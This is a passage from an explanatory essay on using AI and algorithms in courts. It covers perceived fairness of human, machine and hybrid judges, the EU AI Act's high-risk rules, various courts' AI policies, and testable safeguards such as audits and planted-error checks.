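| An algorithm, and a human who only sometimes does her own analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm that no human can overrule | 4.64 | 4.83 |

All four average fairness ratings are above the midpoint of the scale, and they differ only slightly. Participants liked the combination of an algorithm and a full human analysis best, partly because they expected it to be the most accurate. They expected the algorithm alone to be about as accurate as the human alone, but considered it less fair. Expected accuracy therefore cannot explain why they considered full automation less fair, which makes it less likely that better algorithms would close the gap.

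The participants may be wrong to trust the combination of human and software. People who reviewed a lie detector's predictions made more errors than the software did alone, and in Dane County the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) did not clearly improve the judge's decisions. Combining human and software also saves no labour.

More worryingly, participants rated a human who usually relies on the algorithm, and only sometimes does her own analysis, about as fair as a human working alone. People may find this arrangement acceptable because a human remains in charge, even though she checks very little. For example, if an official catches 60% of the machine's errors in the files she analyses, but analyses only one file in five, she catches 12% of the errors overall.

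Adding a human also preserved perceived fairness in an experiment closer to the courts. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to rate a legal decision and varied what they were told about its source. Participants rated an AI judge's decision as significantly less fair than a human judge's, both in its procedure and in how it treated people, but viewed a decision by a human and an AI together much like a human's.

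The sample is too small to show that the two are equally acceptable. If the researchers divided participants evenly into three groups of 88, the 95% interval for a difference between two groups would extend about 0.3 standard deviations in each direction:

1.96 × √(2/88) ≈ 0.30

That is almost half a point on Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's scale, larger than all but the largest difference between two rows in their table. A modest penalty for hybrid decisions could therefore have gone undetected.

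### Fairness compared with what?

People may accept a machine more readily if they distrust the human it would replace. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated a human officer and an algorithm almost the same in the policing scenario (4.51 and 4.50), but rated the human board higher than the algorithm for school admissions (5.15 and 4.70). Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also describe a traffic enforcement experiment by Miller and Keiser, in which black participants preferred a red-light camera to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that black citizens were under-represented in the local force.

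Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, looked for similar differences in bail and sentencing. They gave 1,800 black, Hispanic and white participants descriptions of judges who used different amounts of AI assistance. Participants generally saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who used AI. But black participants considered AI-assisted decisions fairer and more trustworthy than white and Hispanic participants did.

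Fine and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of black adults said that the courts and police treated them less fairly than white people. Someone with that view may have more to gain from a judge who consults a machine. However, a group can rate AI-assisted decisions more highly than other groups do and still prefer a judge without AI. The higher ratings also may not reflect greater faith in machines in particular. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, black participants rated accuracy at 5.65 on average across all the arrangements, compared with 4.75 for everyone else. The difference was smaller for the algorithm alone (5.34 compared with 4.68).

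The kind of case can affect perceived fairness more than whether a human or an algorithm decides it. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave the human arbitrator who refused the camera refund an average fairness rating of 3.59, and the algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence for manslaughter 4.42. The researchers think people may distrust private arbitration, though participants may also have thought that John deserved his money back. Either way, low stakes did not make the decision seem fair, which is a reason for caution about starting automation with arbitration and small claims.

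In the first experiment of *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, 608 Americans imagined bringing a divorce before either a human or an algorithmic judge. The divorce was simple, financially complicated or emotionally complicated. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that participants trusted the human judge more. The gap between human and algorithm did not differ significantly among the three cases. Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025), who review this work in *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, report that confidence in the algorithm was lower when the dispute was emotionally complex. So people may have little objection to a machine dividing a couple's savings but object strongly to one deciding where their children live.

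### Why perceived fairness cannot stand in for accuracy

In the experiment by Demir, Rose and colleagues, telling people who had made a legal decision was enough to change how fair they thought it was, even though this information does not affect whether the decision is correct. Some people might, for example, want a human to work out whether a debt buyer sued in time, even if software would do it just as reliably. A court that relied on fairness ratings could therefore adopt an inaccurate tool because a person signs its output, or reject an accurate one because nobody does.

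People also mean different things by fairness. Kleanthous and Kasinidou asked 150 law students and young legal professionals, who often described it as the absence of discrimination, to define algorithmic fairness. That definition concerns the results, whereas people rated the procedure in John's story. A court could give everyone a patient hearing and still decide against one group too often. It could discover this only by comparing many decisions.

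People's stated views of machines may not predict how they respond to them. Someone might call an AI judge unfair in a survey but give its opinion full weight as a juror. In the Japanese jury experiments by Watamura and colleagues, participants showed no preference for a judge's advice over an AI system's. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* reports in a reanalysis that mitigating circumstances, such as a husband's repeated abuse of the wife who killed him, did change the sentences participants chose. These participants were receiving advice rather than facing a machine's judgment, so they might have felt differently as defendants.

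None of the experiments on human and machine judges tested whether people who had lost a real case obeyed the decision. A half-point difference in fairness ratings on a seven-point scale might mean that many more people refuse to pay, or it might make no practical difference. A court could find out by comparing how often people pay, appeal or ask for a rehearing after similar decisions from a judge and a machine. It would also need to check whether the decisions were correct, because someone who wrongly loses may pay without complaint if the hearing seemed fair.

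Most debt defendants never have a hearing. If the court asked people at the courthouse whether it had treated them fairly, it would miss nearly everyone whose case it had decided from the file alone, including some who should have won and may not know that anything went wrong.

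## Where courts and lawmakers draw the line

Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment considered a human who mostly relies on an algorithm about as fair as a human working alone. Courts and lawmakers have largely settled on a similar arrangement, in which software may help with a case but a human must decide it. They disagree about which kinds of help are harmless, especially in legal research and drafting.

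### The European Union's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act classifies software by its purpose. Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Recital 61, in the act's preamble, cites the risk of bias, errors and opacity as the reason, and adds that the final decision must stay with a human. Courts may still use high-risk software, but it must meet requirements on accuracy and risk control.

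The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the list to particular tools. If a European court used a program to search the cardholder's file and list each payment with its page number, the program would fall outside the high-risk category. If the program also reported that the ownership record met the legal requirement, it would be applying the law to the facts and would probably count as high-risk. A program that drafted the judgment would probably count as high-risk too, because the Commission includes draft orders for payment even when nobody disputes the debt.

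A high-risk tool remains high-risk even if a human reviews its output. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change the tool's purpose, and that the high-risk category itself requires human oversight. Providers also can't avoid the category by splitting a tool into modules that look harmless on their own, because the Commission considers the modules' combined influence on the decision.

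Whether a tool is exempt can depend on when the judge uses it. The exemption covers tools that improve work a human has already completed. It applies to software that compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists facts she has not addressed, provided the software doesn't suggest how to resolve them. If the judge saw the same list before she started writing, the provider would need another ground for exemption.

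The boundary is less convincing for legal research. The Commission exempts a public case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises the results, but it classes as high-risk software that picks precedents by analysing the facts of a case. The difference is hard to see when a judge types the facts of her case into the database's search box, and either tool may leave out the controlling decision.

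The Commission also concedes that errors in an AI transcript of a hearing may affect people's fundamental rights, but it keeps transcription outside the high-risk category because the task is purely technical. Because the category depends on a tool's purpose, a judge should not assume that an exempt tool's errors are rare or easy to spot.

This part of the list does not cover software for the parties' lawyers. A court that used its own software to write an order would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but if the court lets the debt buyer's lawyer prepare the same order, the lawyer can have AI write it without those requirements applying.

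None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. They will cover software already in use by then only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

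### Courts' own policies

Courts have meanwhile written their own policies. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) commits the courts of England and Wales to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that the courts have started with lower-risk uses, such as chronologies and summaries, and that judges may use only approved tools with web access switched off. Earlier guidance for the same judges warns against using AI for legal research or analysis, according to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*.

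Quebec's courts set stricter limits in 2026, a few months after the newspaper La Presse reported that a judge's decision cited nonexistent cases. Their guidelines, described in Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*, forbid generative AI outright for several stages of judicial decision-making.

| Stage | EU draft guidelines | England and Wales | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|
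| Handling documents | Search, transcripts and chronologies are not high-risk | Pilots of summaries, transcripts, chronologies and document analysis | Judges may locate information in specified sources |
| Judging evidence | High-risk | AI may not displace the judge's assessment | Forbidden |
| Legal research | High-risk if the software picks precedents from the facts | Guidance warns against it | AI may not serve as a source of legal authority |
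| Drafting | High-risk, except for polishing the judge's own text | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning | Judges may edit or translate their own text but not generate reasons |
| Adjudication | High-risk, and a human has to make the final decision | AI may not determine the result | Forbidden |

Other courts differ on whether to allow AI for research and drafting. India's High Court of Gujarat allows it for research but not for drafting orders or sentencing, according to Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*. New York's interim policy of October 2025 lets court staff draft with approved tools if they review everything, but forbids judges from using AI to make decisions. Law360 Pulse's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* notes that the approved tools include the free version of ChatGPT, though staff should assume that anything they type into a public model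 will become public. Chinese courts have national software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments, as Ferrari and colleagues describe. A Quebec judge could not use such software to write her reasons.

Both the Commission and the Quebec courts treat polishing a judge's own text as fairly harmless. The Deccan Herald commentary is more cautious, citing studies in which language models lost some of a text's meaning while improving its style. In a judgment, "the cardholder may have paid" could become "the cardholder paid". In Quebec, judges may have AI correct text they have written but should not give it draft judgments, which leaves little for it to correct.

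Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025 is closer to the European approach. Ferrari and colleagues report that it bans some uses, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and requires safeguards for others that it classes as high-risk. As described, this ban would probably not cover the Public Safety Assessment, which does not score personality.

US federal judges still have only interim guidance on verifying AI output. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that officials are slowly moving towards shelving a project to write rules for AI, partly because of worries about the burden on litigators. *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* (Sawicki, 2026) describes practices in individual American courts that range from in-house tools with training to unwritten "don't ask, don't tell" policies.

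### Who checks, and who finds out

Most of these policies make the judge responsible for checking AI output. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes the English requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Quebec requires independent verification and does not let a judge blame the tool for an error. But a judge can breach this duty without anyone noticing, because a signed order looks the same whether or not she has checked the draft.

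The parties cannot easily notice, since they may not know that the court used AI. Article 26 of the AI Act covers notice to the people affected, and Article 86 covers explanations. These provisions will help less with chronologies and searches, which mostly fall outside the high-risk category. The safeguards that Scottish Legal News lists for England and Wales include training, approved tools and a central steering group, but not a duty to tell the parties.

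Sarah Smith, a judge in Illinois, decided to tell them anyway. In August 2026 she issued a standing order explaining that she uses AI for tasks such as editing and summarising, but never delegates decisions to it. She already required lawyers to disclose some of their AI use and thought it unfair to expect less of herself, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. From a general statement like this, the cardholder would learn that the court sometimes summarises files with AI, but not whether it had used AI to summarise hers.

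How much this matters depends on what she wants to challenge. If the judgment ignores her lease, she can say so in an ordinary appeal without knowing who or what wrote it. If she suspects that the judge never saw the lease because a summary left it out, she needs to know that there was a summary, and preferably to read it. The policies in England, New York and Quebec seem to leave her with only the ordinary appeal. A simple improvement would be to give both sides the summary before the hearing, so that each could point out what was missing in time for the judge to consider it.

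### Is help harmless if a human decides?

There is a good case for requiring a human to decide. Someone has to be accountable for a judgment, and nobody can discipline software or remove it from office. A judge also has to give reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal, and may know the subject well enough to catch mistakes. When Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, he took full responsibility for the text and said he already knew the answer.

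That defence works for a paragraph of law that a specialist could have written unaided, but not for a summary of 5,000 pages of testimony, which a judge uses because she has not had time to read all the testimony herself.

Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England, has warned of "hidden dependencies that shape the answer" before the judge has finished reasoning. According to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice*, she fears a slow movement from standard prompts and summaries to standard risk scores, and eventually to standard results, but does not expect a sudden takeover by machines. A court could go through every stage of this change while still obeying the rule that a human must decide.

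Suppose the chronology in the cardholder's case omits the former partner's evidence, and the research tool misses the later decision on hearsay. The judge then decides the case herself, in good faith. She is fully responsible for the decision, and her reasons match the chronology, but the result is wrong because she doesn't know that anything is missing. The cardholder can appeal, but that helps only if she does so and someone on the cardholder's side finds the missing decision.

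The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, wants witnesses to declare that AI has neither generated nor influenced the substance of their statements. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains the council's distinction between generating content and influencing it, for instance by affecting which facts someone selects. Checking the final text for obvious errors would not be enough, because the software might have affected which events the statement emphasises.

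Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) notes that the council's terms of reference excluded judges' own use of AI. There is reason to be stricter with witnesses, because a court wants their own memories, while judges have long had help from clerks and lawyers. But if, as the council argues, a witness can read an AI-written statement carefully and still miss its influence, a judge can miss the influence of an AI-written summary in the same way.

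The human-decision rule also makes no distinction between kinds of review, so a judge's signature would satisfy it whether the review improved the result or made it worse. Law students who could open the quoted page corrected most of the debt software's errors, but people who reviewed a lie detector's predictions made the results worse.

### Safeguards that a court can test

A duty to verify is easy to write but very hard to enforce. Some other safeguards leave evidence that a court can examine afterwards.

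| Safeguard | What the court can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | Whether the quoted page supports the statement | Anything the software left out |
| Recorded first view | How often judges change their answer after seeing the machine's | Errors in the material they read first |
| Sampling audit | The error rate in finished cases, including uncontested ones | Rare errors, and errors the auditors also make |
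| Time for review | Whether the workload allows a full reading | Whether anyone does the reading |

Cited sources are the easiest to introduce, and the debt trial suggests that they help reviewers. A court could also check a few of each tool's citations every month to see whether the tool's accuracy had changed after an update.

The judge could record her first view by entering "grant" or "refuse" with a sentence of reasons before the software shows her its draft. This adds little work, provided she would have read the file anyway. Lay people who made their own judgment first were still swayed by a wrong rating, so the record may be more useful as evidence of the software's influence than as protection against it. Auditors could start with the cases in which a judge switched to the software's answer.

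A sampling audit is the only one of these safeguards that reliably reaches people who never respond to a claim. Suppose auditors re-examine *n* random files and find no judgment that the court should have refused. The court can then be 95% confident that the true error rate is below *r*, where

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

With 300 files, *r* is about 1%. At the law students' pace of 14.1 minutes a file, reading them once takes about 70 hours, or 210 hours if three people mark each file. A court with 30,000 requests a year could manage that. But even a perfect result would be consistent with up to 300 wrong judgments a year.

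A court could test whether staff catch the machine's mistakes by planting known errors in practice files and counting the corrections. An audit of finished cases cannot show this, because a low error count could also mean that the machine makes few mistakes. If staff corrected 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%. Staff may be more careful if they know which files are tests, so the practice files should look like ordinary ones.

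Staff time is the most expensive safeguard. Reading all 30,000 debt files would take 7,050 hours a year at the students' pace and 2,000 at the attorneys' pace of four minutes per file, a difference of roughly three full-time jobs. A court that tells its staff to verify everything without paying for those hours is probably asking for more than they can do, and they will have to choose for themselves what to skip. The English pilots examined how much human checking AI outputs need, and a court could use results like those to set the workload before it buys the software.
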